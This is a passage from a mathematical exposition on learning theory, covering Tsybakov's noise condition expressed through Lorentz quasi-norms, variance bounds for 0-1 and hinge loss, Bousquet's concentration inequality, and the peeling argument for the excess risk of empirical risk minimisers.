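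This calculation can still give too large a bound, because it uses the entropy of the whole class. Non-decreasing functions from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ have $L_2$ entropy of about $1/\varepsilon$, which gives a bound of order $r^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ on the local complexity. Giné and Koltchinskii show that the local complexity near the zero function is at most of order $\sqrt{r/n}$, up to logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. A non-decreasing function with a small second moment can be large only near the right end of the interval, so the envelope of the neighbourhood is also small.

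## Label noise near the decision boundary and its Lorentz-space form

The local bounds cover classifiers that disagree with the best one with probability at most $r$. To apply them to an empirical risk minimiser, we need small excess risk to imply rare disagreement, which can fail if $\eta$ stays near 1/2 over a large region. Where a classifier $h$ disagrees with $h^*$, the squared loss difference, which controls the variance, is 1, and its ratio to the added risk is

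$$w(x)=\frac{1}{|2\eta(x)-1|}.$$

The function $w$ equals 1 where the label is certain, 50 where $\eta=0.51$, and infinity where both labels are equally likely. The noise conditions limit how often $w$ is large. In this section, $\mathcal E(h)=R(h)-R(h^*)$ is the excess risk over the Bayes classifier $h^*$.

### Massart's condition and Tsybakov's

Massart's condition requires that, for some $m>0$, $|2\eta(x)-1|\ge m$ at every input. The earlier example with $\eta$ equal to 0.9 or 0.1 satisfies it with $m=0.8$. Random classification noise, which flips every label with the same probability below 1/2, also satisfies it. Under this condition, the identity for excess risk gives $\mathcal E(h)\ge m\,P(h\ne h^*)$, so $h$ and $h^*$ disagree with probability at most $\mathcal E(h)/m$.

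This rules out many ordinary distributions. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, point to logistic regression, where $\eta(x)=1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$ for a linear score $s$. Massart's condition holds there only if the score stays away from zero, so that no inputs lie near the boundary. Tsybakov's condition allows such inputs but limits their probability:

$$P(|2\eta(X)-1|\le t)\le C\,t^q\quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

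The number $q\ge0$ is the noise exponent. In the logistic example, $|2\eta-1|=\tanh(|s|/2)$. If $s(X)$ has a bounded density, the probability is therefore at most of order $t$, so $q=1$.

Every distribution satisfies the condition with $q=0$ and $C=1$. A distribution that satisfies it with exponent $q$ also satisfies it with every smaller exponent, because only $t\le1$ matters and $t^q$ falls as $q$ grows. Massart's condition is the limiting case $q=\infty$. Steinwart and Scovel (2007), in *Fast Rates for Support Vector Machines Using Gaussian Kernels*, require the inequality only at small $t$, which for finite $q$ changes only the constant.

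### Rearrangements and Lorentz norms

Tsybakov's condition is a bound on the tail of $w$. Lorentz spaces classify functions by their tails, more finely than the $L_p$ spaces do.

The decreasing rearrangement of a function $f$ on a probability space is

$$f^{\#}(u)=\inf\{\lambda\ge0: P(|f|>\lambda)\le u\},\qquad 0<u<1.$$

The symbol $f^{\#}$ follows David (2018), *A few notes on Lorentz spaces*; most texts write $f^*$, which would clash with $h^*$ here. Suppose $f$ equals 3 with probability 0.2, 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Then $f^{\#}(u)$ is 3 for $u<0.2$, 1 for $0.2\le u<0.7$, and 0 for $u\ge 0.7$. Rearranging sorts the values of $f$ from largest to smallest, keeping their probabilities but discarding where $f$ takes them.

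The $L_p$ norm depends only on these sorted values, since $E|f|^p=\int_0^1\big(u^{1/p}f^{\#}(u)\big)^p\,du/u$. The Lorentz quasi-norm $\|f\|_{p,r}$ replaces the outer power $p$ by a second exponent $r$, so $r=p$ gives back the $L_p$ norm. The two extreme cases are

$$\|f\|_{p,\infty}=\sup_{0<u<1}u^{1/p}f^{\#}(u)=\sup_{\lambda>0}\lambda\,P(|f|>\lambda)^{1/p},\qquad \|f\|_{p,1}=\int_0^1u^{1/p-1}f^{\#}(u)\,du.$$

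A function lies in $L_{p,\infty}$, also called weak $L_p$, exactly when its tail probability is at most a constant times $\lambda^{-p}$. Membership of $L_{p,1}$ takes slightly more than a finite $p$th moment. Here are four functions of a uniform $x$ on $(0,1]$, with $p=2$:

| Function | $L_{2,\infty}$ | $L_2$ | $L_{2,1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator of a set of probability $s$ | $\sqrt s$ | $\sqrt s$ | $2\sqrt s$ |
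| $x^{-1/4}$ | 1 | 1.41 | 4 |
| $x^{-1/2}/(2-\log x)$ | 0.5 | 0.71 | infinite |
| $x^{-1/2}$ | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The function $x^{-1/4}$ is its own rearrangement, so its entry in the last column is $\int_0^1u^{-1/2}u^{-1/4}\,du=4$ and its entry in the first is the supremum of $u^{1/4}$, which is 1. The function $x^{-1/2}$ is in weak $L_2$ although its second moment is infinite.

These are called quasi-norms because the triangle inequality can fail. In $L_{1,\infty}$ on $(0,1)$, the functions $1/x$ and $1/(1-x)$ both have size 1, but their sum is at least 4 everywhere and has size 4. For $p>1$ the weak quasi-norm is equivalent to a true norm, a standard fact listed in *Concentration et randomisation universelle de sous-espaces propres* (2015).

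### The noise exponent as a tail condition on w

Steinwart and Scovel note that a distribution has noise exponent $q>0$ exactly when $w=1/|2\eta-1|$ lies in $L_{q,\infty}$. The proof is a change of variable. Since $|2\eta-1|\le t$ means $w\ge1/t$, putting $\lambda=1/t$ gives

$$\sup_{t>0}t^{-q}P(|2\eta(X)-1|\le t)=\sup_{\lambda>0}\lambda^qP(w\ge\lambda)=\|w\|_{q,\infty}^q.$$

(The quasi-norm is defined with $w>\lambda$ instead of $w\ge\lambda$, but the supremum is the same.) The left side is the smallest constant that works in Tsybakov's condition. From here on $C$ is that constant, so $C=\|w\|_{q,\infty}^q$. It is at least 1 because $|2\eta-1|$ never exceeds 1.

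Ko and colleagues state the equivalence for $|2\eta-1|$ rather than its reciprocal. Every distribution satisfies the resulting Lorentz condition, since $|2\eta-1|\le1$ implies $\lambda^qP(|2\eta-1|>\lambda)\le1$ for all $\lambda$ and $q$. If all labels are fair coin tosses, the quasi-norm of $|2\eta-1|$ is zero for every $q$, but the distribution's only noise exponent is $q=0$.

Ko and colleagues' noise condition also differs at exact ties, where $\eta(X)=\tfrac12$, because they bound $P(0<|\eta(X)-\tfrac12|\le t)$. If $\eta=1/2$ on half of the inputs and $\eta=1$ on the rest, their condition holds with every exponent. But a classifier that contradicts $h^*$ only on the first half has zero excess risk and disagrees with $h^*$ with probability 1/2. To bound disagreement by excess risk, the condition must include ties, as Steinwart and Scovel's does.

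### From rare noise to small variance

Let $B$ be the set of inputs where $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. For any threshold $t$, the part of $B$ where $|2\eta-1|>t$ contributes at least $t$ times its probability to the excess risk, so

$$\mathcal E(h)\ge t\,P(B\cap\{|2\eta-1|>t\})\ge t\,\big(P(B)-Ct^q\big).$$

Choose $t$ so that $Ct^q=P(B)/2$. The right side becomes $\tfrac12P(B)\,(P(B)/2C)^{1/q}$, and solving for $P(B)$ gives the variance condition

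$$P(h\ne h^*)\le2\,C^{1/(q+1)}\,\mathcal E(h)^{q/(q+1)}.$$

*Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) contains the version of the bound that uses the best single threshold. Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*, get a better constant by integrating over thresholds. Excess risk is the integral over $s$ of $P(B\cap\{|2\eta-1|>s\})$, and this integrand is at least $P(B)-Cs^q$. Integrating up to $s=(P(B)/C)^{1/q}$ replaces the factor 2 by $(1+1/q)^{q/(q+1)}$, which is 1.41 at $q=1$. No smaller constant is possible in general, because equality holds if $P(|2\eta-1|\le t)$ is exactly $Ct^q$ and $h$ errs exactly on the noisiest inputs.

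The second proof uses the Lorentz norms. Its main tool is Hölder's inequality for Lorentz spaces: if $1/p+1/p'=1$ and $p>1$, then

$$E|fg|\le\|f\|_{p,\infty}\,\|g\|_{p',1}.$$

This follows from the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, $E|fg|\le\int_0^1f^{\#}(u)g^{\#}(u)\,du$, which David proves. The expected product is largest when the large values of both functions fall on the same inputs. The integrand is the product of $u^{1/p}f^{\#}(u)$ and $u^{1/p'-1}g^{\#}(u)$. The first factor is at most $\|f\|_{p,\infty}$, and the second integrates to $\|g\|_{p',1}$.

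Now take $p=p'=2$, $f=w^{q/2}$ and $g=\mathbf 1_B$. The tail bound on $w$ gives $\|w^{q/2}\|_{2,\infty}=\sqrt C$, and the table above gives $\|\mathbf 1_B\|_{2,1}=2\sqrt{P(B)}$. Hence

$$E[w^{q/2}\mathbf 1_B]\le2\sqrt{C\,P(B)}.$$

On $B$, the number 1 is the product of $|2\eta-1|^{q/(q+2)}$ and $(w^{q/2})^{2/(q+2)}$. The ordinary Hölder inequality applied to this product gives

$$P(B)\le\mathcal E(h)^{q/(q+2)}\big(2\sqrt{C\,P(B)}\big)^{2/(q+2)},$$

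and solving for $P(B)$ gives $P(B)\le(4C)^{1/(q+1)}\mathcal E(h)^{q/(q+1)}$. The exponent is the same as before. The constant agrees with the first proof's at $q=1$ and is smaller for $q>1$: at $q=3$ and $C=1$ it is 1.41 instead of 2, against a best possible 1.24.

If $w$ had a finite $q$th moment, the ordinary Hölder inequality would be enough, with constant $(Ew^q)^{1/(q+1)}$. But a distribution whose tail is exactly $Ct^q$ near zero has $Ew^q=\infty$, so this shorter proof works only for exponents below the true $q$, while the Lorentz norm also covers $q$ itself.

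The converse is true if the variance condition holds for every measurable classifier. The classifier that differs from $h^*$ exactly where $|2\eta-1|\le t$ has excess risk at most $tF(t)$, where $F(t)$ is the probability of that set. The variance condition then gives $F(t)\le c\,(tF(t))^{q/(q+1)}$, which rearranges to $F(t)\le c^{q+1}t^q$. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) also proves the bound on disagreement and a converse.

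### An example with every exponent

Steinwart and Scovel consider $X$ uniform on $[-1,1]$ with $|2\eta(x)-1|=|x|^\gamma$ for some $\gamma>0$. Let $\eta$ be above 1/2 for positive $x$ and below it for negative $x$. Then

$$P(|X|^\gamma\le t)=P(|X|\le t^{1/\gamma})=t^{1/\gamma}\quad\text{for } t\le1,$$

so $q=1/\gamma$ and $C=1$. The variance exponent is $q/(q+1)=1/(1+\gamma)$.

We can check this without the general theorem. Among classifiers that disagree with $h^*$ with probability $s$, the one that disagrees exactly on $[-s,s]$ has the smallest excess risk, which equals $\int_0^sx^\gamma\,dx=s^{1+\gamma}/(1+\gamma)$. The largest possible disagreement probability at excess risk $\mathcal E$ is therefore $\big((1+\gamma)\mathcal E\big)^{1/(1+\gamma)}$, as long as this is at most 1.

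| $\gamma$ | $q$ | Variance exponent | Largest disagreement at $\mathcal E=0.01$ | At $\mathcal E=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.061 | 0.0028 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.31 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

At $\gamma=4$, a classifier whose risk is within 0.01 percentage points of the Bayes risk can still disagree with the Bayes classifier on more than a fifth of all inputs.

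Exponents above 1 need $\eta$ to change abruptly at the boundary. In the example they occur only for $\gamma<1$, where $\eta$ has infinite slope at zero. More generally, if $X$ is uniform on an interval and $\eta$ crosses 1/2 inside it with slope at most $L$, then $|2\eta-1|\le t$ holds within distance $t/(2L)$ of the crossing. The probability that $|2\eta-1|\le t$ is therefore at least of order $t$, so $q$ is at most 1.

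### One condition, several parameters

Authors parametrise the same condition in incompatible ways, and several of them use the letter $\alpha$.

| Work and symbol | In terms of $q$ | Value at $q=1$ | Value at $q=3$ | Massart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinwart and Scovel, $q$ | $q$ | 1 | 3 | $\infty$ |
| Ko and colleagues, $\alpha$ | $q$ | 1 | 3 | $\infty$ |
| Ko and colleagues, $\kappa$ | $q/(q+1)$ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
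| Hanneke and colleagues, $\alpha$ | $q/(q+1)$ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Mohri and Zhong; Mao and colleagues, $\alpha$ | $q/(q+1)$ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, $\alpha$ | $q/(q+1)$ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Bernstein exponent | $q/(q+1)$ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

Thus $\alpha=1$ is the moderate case $q=1$ for Ko and colleagues, but Massart noise for Hanneke and colleagues. Steinwart and Scovel also use $\alpha$, both for the variance exponent in their general theorem and for a geometric exponent described below. *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* writes the variance condition as a lower bound on excess risk, so the exponent there is the reciprocal, $1/\alpha=1+1/q$.

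The constants also differ. Several papers bound the probability that $|\eta-\tfrac12|\le t$, which is the event $|2\eta-1|\le2t$, so their constant is larger by a factor of $2^q$. Hanneke and colleagues use a complicated constant built from a number $a$. With this constant, the proof that uses the best single threshold gives exactly $P(h\ne h^*)\le a\,\mathcal E(h)^\alpha$.

Hanneke and colleagues call that last inequality the Bernstein class condition when it is assumed for every $h$ in a given class containing $h^*$. Tsybakov's condition implies it, but a small class can satisfy it under much worse noise. For example, the class $\{h^*, 1-h^*\}$ satisfies it with exponent 1 for every distribution with $\mathcal E(1-h^*)>0$, because the only inequality to check is the one for $1-h^*$.

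### When the best classifier is outside the class

Both proofs compare $h$ with the Bayes classifier $h^*$, while the basic inequality compares the ERM with $h_{\mathcal F}$, the best member of the class. If $h^*$ is not in the class, this difference matters even when no inputs are difficult.

Let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, with $\eta=0.9$ for $x\ge1/2$ and $\eta=0.1$ below, so Massart's condition holds with $m=0.8$. If the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", both have risk 1/2, so both have zero excess risk over the class. They disagree at every input, so no positive power of that excess risk can bound the probability that they disagree.

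A weaker bound survives. Write $\kappa=q/(q+1)$ and let $c$ be the constant in the variance condition. By the triangle inequality $P(h\ne h_{\mathcal F})$ is at most $P(h\ne h^*)+P(h_{\mathcal F}\ne h^*)$, so

$$P(h\ne h_{\mathcal F})\le c\,\big(R(h)-R(h_{\mathcal F})\big)^{\kappa}+2c\,\big(R(h_{\mathcal F})-R(h^*)\big)^{\kappa}.$$

The second term depends only on the approximation error. If the class grows with the sample and that error tends to zero, the term vanishes too.

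### The variance bound for the hinge loss

A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the score function, so Steinwart and Scovel need a variance condition for the hinge loss. Let $\ell_f$ be the hinge loss of a score $f$, and let $f^*$ minimise the hinge risk over all functions. Then $f^*$ equals $+1$ where $\eta>1/2$ and $-1$ where $\eta<1/2$.

The proof starts with a single input. If $\eta>1/2$ and the score is $v\in[-1,1]$, the loss is $1-v$ higher than that of $f^*$ for label 1 and $1-v$ lower for the other label. The difference has second moment $(1-v)^2$ and mean $(2\eta-1)(1-v)$, so their ratio is $(1-v)\,w\le2w$, where $w=1/|2\eta-1|$. Steinwart and Scovel also check scores outside $[-1,1]$ and find that the ratio never exceeds $|v|+2w$. Thus $w$ plays the same role as it does for the 0-1 loss.

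They then split the inputs at a threshold on $w$. Where $w$ is small, they bound the second moment by a multiple of the mean. The rest has small probability, and the loss difference there is at most $\|f\|_\infty+1$. With the best threshold, every bounded score function satisfies

$$P(\ell_f-\ell_{f^*})^2\le\big(\|w\|_{q,\infty}^{q}+2\big)\,(\|f\|_\infty+1)^{\frac{q+2}{q+1}}\,\big(P(\ell_f-\ell_{f^*})\big)^{\frac{q}{q+1}}.$$

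Steinwart and Scovel's lemma has the norm to the first power, but with the standard quasi-norm, the tail bound in their proof requires the $q$th power shown here. The two constants are equal at $q=1$, and for $q<1$ the printed constant is larger than necessary. For $q>1$ it can be too small for the proof. For example, with $q=2$ and $C=100$, the printed constant is 12 and the one above is 102. The exponents, and hence the rates, do not change.

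Unlike the 0-1 version, the bound depends on the size of the scores and worsens if the training method allows very large ones. Steinwart and Scovel therefore later prove a lemma showing that the fitted functions are much smaller than the penalty alone guarantees. Their bound for the penalised problem compares $f$ with the best penalised function instead of $f^*$, and has an additional term proportional to the approximation error raised to the power $q/(q+1)$, as in the 0-1 calculation above.

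### Noise in the wrong places

The Lorentz norm of $w$ depends only on its rearrangement, so moving the noisy inputs around does not change $q$ or $C$. For this reason Steinwart and Scovel prefer the name "noise condition" to the common "margin condition", which suggests a condition on the geometry near the boundary.

Suppose again that $|2\eta(x)-1|=|x|^\gamma$ on $[-1,1]$. We divide the interval into $k$ equal cells and put a horizontally compressed copy of this function in each, so that $\eta$ crosses 1/2 at the centre of every cell, alternately upward and downward. The distribution of $|2\eta(X)-1|$ is the same for every $k$, but the Bayes classifier changes its prediction $k$ times. A threshold classifier attains the Bayes risk when $k=1$, but even the best one has risk close to 1/2 when $k=1{,}000$. The noise condition therefore needs a separate assumption on the complexity of the Bayes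 classifier, such as an entropy bound.

The noise can also occur where there is no decision boundary. If $\eta(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12|x|^\gamma$ on the whole interval, $h^*$ predicts 1 everywhere and the exponent is still $1/\gamma$.

To control the location, Steinwart and Scovel add a geometric noise condition. Let $\tau(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the part of the input space where the Bayes classifier predicts the other label or the labels tie. In $D$ dimensions, the distribution has geometric noise exponent $a$ if

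$$E\big[\,|2\eta(X)-1|\,e^{-\tau(X)^2/t}\big]\le C't^{aD/2}\quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

The condition holds if inputs close to the boundary are rare, or if they are common but very noisy. In the second case, the approximating function can be wrong on these inputs because errors there add little to the excess risk. Noise near the boundary thus helps the approximation but weakens the variance condition.

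Steinwart and Scovel use Hölder's inequality for Lorentz spaces to relate the noise exponent $q$ to the geometric exponent. If $|2\eta-1|\le c\,\tau^\gamma$ and $q\ge1$, the geometric exponent is $(q+1)\gamma/D$. For $q<1$ the Hölder inequality is unavailable, and a thresholding argument gives every exponent below $(q+1)\gamma/D$. In the example with $|x|^\gamma$, the formula gives $1+\gamma$.

### Why nobody knows q in advance

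The exponent describes the limit $t\to0$, so no finite sample can determine it. For example, if $X$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$ and $|2\eta(x)-1|=|x|$, then $q=1$. If we change this distribution only by setting $\eta(x)=1/2$ whenever $|x|<0.001$, exact ties have probability 0.001 and the only exponent is $q=0$.

The probabilities of any event under the two distributions differ by at most $0.001^2/4=2.5\times10^{-7}$ for a single labelled example, and by at most 0.0025 for 10,000 examples. Any test therefore raises a false alarm under the first distribution almost as often as it detects the second.

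This does less damage to the bounds than it seems to. Under the second distribution a classifier can disagree with $h^*$ for free only where $|x|<0.001$, so

$$P(h\ne h^*)\le0.001+\sqrt{2\,\mathcal E(h)}.$$

At excess risk 0.0001 the right side is 0.015, compared with 0.014 under the first distribution. Steinwart and Scovel's general theorem for penalised learning allows such an additive constant in the variance condition. At a given sample size, only the amount of noise above a certain scale matters, even though the definition of $q$ concerns arbitrarily small $t$.

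Not knowing $q$ is a bigger problem for a learning method that needs it as an input. The penalty and kernel width that give Steinwart and Scovel's best rates depend on both the noise exponent and the geometric exponent. They remark that these exponents are typically not available, and at the time they knew of no method that adapted to both. For the 0-1 loss, Ko and colleagues credit Tsybakov's 2004 paper with an estimator that reaches the optimal rate without knowing the noise exponent, although it uses the entropy of the class.

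### Counting only the noise that the class can hit

Tsybakov's condition counts every noisy input, including those where all the classifiers under consideration agree with $h^*$. Mohri and Zhong drop these. They define the model margin of $h$ at $x$ as the conditional probability of the Bayes label minus that of the label $h$ predicts. With two labels it is

$$\mu(h,x)=|2\eta(x)-1|\,\mathbf 1\{h(x)\ne h^*(x)\}.$$

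The model-margin noise condition requires that $P(0<\mu(h,X)\le t)\le Ct^q$ for every $h$ in the class and every $t>0$. It follows from Tsybakov's condition, since a small positive model margin implies a small $|2\eta-1|$. Mohri and Zhong's integration argument applies unchanged and bounds $P(\mu(h,X)>0)$ with the same exponent and constant. Disagreements at exact ties have zero model margin, so the bound does not cover them and controls the variance only if ties have probability zero.

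Their example of the gap between the two conditions is a class whose only member is $h^*$. The model margin is then zero however bad the noise, but there is nothing to learn. For a less trivial example, let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let the class consist of thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, with the Bayes threshold at 0.5. Suppose $|2\eta-1|=0.8$ except between 0.8 and 1, where it dips to zero at $x=0.9$ like $(x-0.9)^4$. Tsybakov's exponent is 1/4, which gives only $P(h\ne h^*)\le c\,\mathcal E(h)^{1/5}$. But classifiers in the class can disagree with $h^*$ only between 0.4 and 0.6, where $|2\eta-1|=0.8$, so $P(h\ne h^*)=\mathcal E(h)/0.8$, as under Massart noise.

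For most standard classes, though, the gain disappears. Suppose the class contains some classifier $h$ together with its opposite, $1-h$. At every input exactly one of the two disagrees with $h^*$. Adding the model-margin conditions for both gives

$$P(0<|2\eta(X)-1|\le t)\le2Ct^q,$$

which, apart from ties, is Tsybakov's condition with twice the constant. The two constant classifiers are such a pair. Half-spaces include them, and so does any class of neural networks whose output unit has an adjustable bias. For these classes the new condition is Tsybakov's condition again, so it cannot improve the exponent.

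The weakness comes from requiring the inequality for every classifier in the class, including very bad ones such as the opposite of $h^*$. The Bernstein class condition also applies to the whole class, but a bad classifier satisfies it easily because its excess risk is large.

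## Concentration inequalities restricted to a neighbourhood of the best classifier

The variance condition and the local entropy bounds leave two gaps in a proof about the ERM. The entropy bounds concern the average over all samples, while a guarantee should hold for nearly every sample. The reasoning is also circular, because we must assume the ERM is close to $h^*$ to prove that it is.

A concentration inequality closes the first gap, and dividing the class into shells closes the second. Assume for now that the class contains $h^*$, and write $g_h=\ell_h-\ell_{h^*}$ for the loss difference of $h$. Its mean $Pg_h$ is the excess risk $\mathcal E(h)$, and the basic inequality becomes $\mathcal E(\hat h)\le(P-P_n)g_{\hat h}$.

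### McDiarmid's inequality and Bousquet's

Let $A$ be a set of classifiers and let $Z=\sup_{h\in A}(P-P_n)g_h$. We want to know how far the random variable $Z$ can rise above its mean $EZ$.

McDiarmid's inequality covers any function of independent examples that changes by a bounded amount when one example changes. Since $g_h$ takes only the values $-1$, 0 and 1, replacing one example changes $Z$ by at most $2/n$. The inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$,

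$$Z\le EZ+\sqrt{\frac{2x}{n}}.$$

The second term does not depend on the variance, so it is the same whether the classifiers in $A$ disagree with $h^*$ on half of all inputs or on one in a million.

Talagrand proved the first inequality of this kind that takes the variance into account, and Bousquet later found a version with explicit constants. Let $\sigma^2$ be the largest variance of $g_h$ over $A$. Bousquet's inequality states that, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$,

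$$Z\le EZ+\sqrt{\frac{2x(\sigma^2+4EZ)}{n}}+\frac{2x}{3n}.$$

The expected supremum $EZ$ carries all the dependence on the richness of $A$. The entropy integral bounds it.

Without the $4EZ$, the square root would be $\sqrt{2x\sigma^2/n}$, the level that a normal variable with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$ exceeds with probability at most $e^{-x}$. So apart from $EZ$, the supremum over a possibly infinite set fluctuates about as much as the average of its most variable member. The $4EZ$ accounts for functions that vary more on the sample than under $P$, and the expected supremum controls how much more.

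The last term comes from the range of the functions, since $g_h$ is never more than 2 from its mean. The bound would be false without this term. For example, if a function equals 1 on an event of probability $10^{-6}$ and 0 elsewhere, a sample of 10,000 contains the event with probability about 1%, and the sample average is then at least $10^{-4}$. For a failure probability of 0.1%, the normal term is only about $3.7\times10^{-5}$.

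At $n=10{,}000$ and $x=3$, a failure probability of 5%, McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.0245 to $EZ$. If the classifiers in $A$ disagree with $h^*$ on at most 1% of inputs, the variance part of Bousquet's inequality is 0.00245. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, the variance part is also 0.0245, and the other terms make Bousquet's bound larger than McDiarmid's. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) note in *Local Rademacher Complexities* that McDiarmid's simpler inequality does better on the full class when only a trivial bound on the variance is available. The gain from Bousquet's inequality comes entirely from applying it to sets with small variance.

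Talagrand's own inequality, in the form that Giné and Koltchinskii use, bounds the probability that a supremum of sums deviates from its mean by $t$ in either direction. If $c$ bounds the functions and $v$ is at least the expected value of the largest sum of squares, that probability is at most

$$K\exp\Big\{-\frac{t}{Kc}\log\Big(1+\frac{tc}{v}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $K$ is an unspecified universal constant. For small $t$ the logarithm is about $tc/v$, and the exponent is proportional to $t^2/v$, as for a normal variable. For large $t$ it is close to linear in $t$, as for counts of rare events. Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization*, uses Bousquet's inequality together with a lower-tail counterpart due to Klein, which is necessary when we want to estimate complexities from data.

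### A complete proof for a finite class

With finitely many classifiers, each one can have its own variance and no supremum is needed. Suppose there are $N$ of them and Massart's condition holds, so that $P(h\ne h^*)\le\mathcal E(h)/m$. The variance of $g_h$ is at most $Pg_h^2=P(h\neq h^*)$. Bousquet's inequality for a set with one member has $EZ=0$ and reduces to a classical inequality of Bernstein. A union bound over the $N$ classifiers shows that, with probability at least $1-Ne^{-x}$, every $h$ satisfies

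$$(P-P_n)g_h\le\sqrt{\frac{2x\,\mathcal E(h)}{mn}}+\frac{2x}{3n}.$$

The ERM is one of these classifiers, so by the basic inequality its excess risk is at most the right-hand side at $h=\hat h$. Now $\mathcal E(\hat h)$ stands on both sides. Because $2\sqrt{uv}\le u+v$, the square root is at most $\tfrac12\mathcal E(\hat h)+x/(mn)$. Subtracting $\tfrac12\mathcal E(\hat h)$ from both sides and doubling gives

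$$\mathcal E(\hat h)\le\Big(\frac2m+\frac43\Big)\frac xn.$$

With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples, a failure probability of 5% and $m=0.8$, we have $x=\log 20{,}000\approx9.9$ and the bound is 0.0038. Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.046 for the same numbers without the noise condition. The rate has improved from $n^{-1/2}$ to $1/n$.

The bound on $\mathcal E(\hat h)$ is circular but still useful, because it contains only the square root of $\mathcal E(\hat h)$. If $\mathcal E(\hat h) \le c\sqrt{\mathcal E(\hat h)}$, then $\mathcal E(\hat h) \le c^2$, which is small when $c$ is small.

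### Shells and the critical radius

A finite union bound over individual classifiers cannot cover an infinite class, so we group the classifiers by excess risk and apply Bousquet's inequality once to each group. Let $\mathcal F(\delta)$ be the set of classifiers in $\mathcal F$ with excess risk at most $\delta$, which Koltchinskii calls the $\delta$-minimal set. The size of $\mathcal F(\delta)$ enters the inequality in two ways.

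$V(\delta)$ is the largest probability with which a classifier in the neighbourhood disagrees with $h^*$. Under the variance condition, $V(\delta)\le c\,\delta^{\kappa}$ with $\kappa=q/(q+1)$. The neighbourhood has $L_2$ radius $\sqrt{V(\delta)}$ around $h^*$, so by the triangle inequality its $L_2$ diameter is at most $2\sqrt{V(\delta)}$.

The other quantity is the expected supremum $\varphi(\delta)=E\sup_{h\in\mathcal F(\delta)}(P-P_n)g_h$. Every loss difference $g_h$ with $h\in\mathcal F(\delta)$ has second moment at most $c\,\delta^\kappa$, so symmetrisation gives $\varphi(\delta)\le 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G(c\,\delta^\kappa))$. The entropy integral controls this local Rademacher complexity.

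Bousquet's inequality then bounds the supremum over $\mathcal F(\delta)$, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$, by

$$U(\delta)=\varphi(\delta)+\sqrt{\frac{2x\,(V(\delta)+4\varphi(\delta))}{n}}+\frac{2x}{3n}.$$

The critical radius $\delta^*$ is the smallest number such that $U(\delta)\le\delta/2$ for every $\delta\ge\delta^*$. In the standard examples, the fluctuation $U(\delta)$ grows more slowly than $\delta$, so it is above $\delta/2$ when $\delta<\delta^*$ and below $\delta/2$ when $\delta>\delta^*$.

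The ERM has excess risk at most $\delta^*$ with high probability. For the proof, let $\delta_j=2^j\delta^*$ and put in the $j$th shell all classifiers with excess risk above $\delta_{j-1}$ and at most $\delta_j$. Excess risk never exceeds 1, so $J=\lceil\log_2(1/\delta^*)\rceil$ shells contain every classifier with excess risk above $\delta^*$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-Je^{-x}$, the supremum over $\mathcal F(\delta_j)$ is at most $U(\delta_j)$ for all $J$ values of $j$ at once. Suppose now that the ERM lies in shell $j$. Then

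$$\mathcal E(\hat h)\le(P-P_n)g_{\hat h}\le U(\delta_j)\le\tfrac12\delta_j=\delta_{j-1}<\mathcal E(\hat h),$$

which is impossible. The ERM therefore lies in no shell, and $\mathcal E(\hat h)\le\delta^*$.

Statisticians call this technique peeling or slicing. The argument rules out each more distant shell separately, using a variance bound suited to that shell, so it doesn't need to assume that the ERM is near $h^*$. Van der Laan organises many such proofs in the same order: a basic inequality, a uniform local concentration bound, and the solution of a fixed-point inequality.

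Using $J$ shells adds a factor of $J$ to the failure probability. If $\delta^*=10^{-4}$, there are 14 shells, and raising $x$ by 2.7 offsets this factor. When simple concave functions bound $\varphi$ and $V$, Koltchinskii removes the factor by rescaling the functions in all shells to a common size and applying the concentration inequality once. Giné and Koltchinskii let $x$ grow with the distance of the shell from $h^*$, so the failure probabilities form a rapidly decreasing series whose sum does not depend on the number of shells.

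### The threshold example

We can now find the rate for the earlier example with $X$ uniform on $[-1,1]$ and $|2\eta(x)-1|=|x|^\gamma$, where $\eta$ crosses 1/2 upwards at 0. The class consists of the classifiers $h_t$ with threshold $t$, so $h^*=h_0$. If $|t|=s$, the classifiers $h_t$ and $h^*$ disagree on an interval of length $s$. This has probability $s/2$, and the excess risk is

$$\frac12\int_0^sx^\gamma\,dx=\frac{s^{\gamma+1}}{2(\gamma+1)}.$$

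Thus $\mathcal F(\delta)$ consists of the thresholds with $|t|\le s$, where $s$ solves $s^{\gamma+1}=2(\gamma+1)\delta$.

The local bound for thresholds gives the order $\sqrt{s/n}$ for the expected supremum, and a random walk argument gives an explicit constant. Only the sample points in $[-s,s]$ matter. After symmetrisation, we sort these points by their distance from 0, separately on each side, so that the signed sum for $h_t$ is a partial sum of a random walk with steps $\pm1$. By Doob's inequality, the mean square of the largest partial sum of a $k$-step walk is at most $4k$. With $M$ points in the interval, the largest absolute sum on either side therefore has expectation at most $2\sqrt M$. Since $M$ has mean $ns$, multiplying by the symmetrisation factor of 2 and dividing by $n$ gives $\varphi(\delta)\le4\sqrt{s/n}$.

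The variance part of $U$ has the same order $\sqrt{s/n}$, and the range term is smaller. Leaving constants aside, the critical radius is where the excess risk $s^{\gamma+1}$ equals the fluctuation $\sqrt{s/n}$. This gives $s=n^{-1/(2\gamma+1)}$ and

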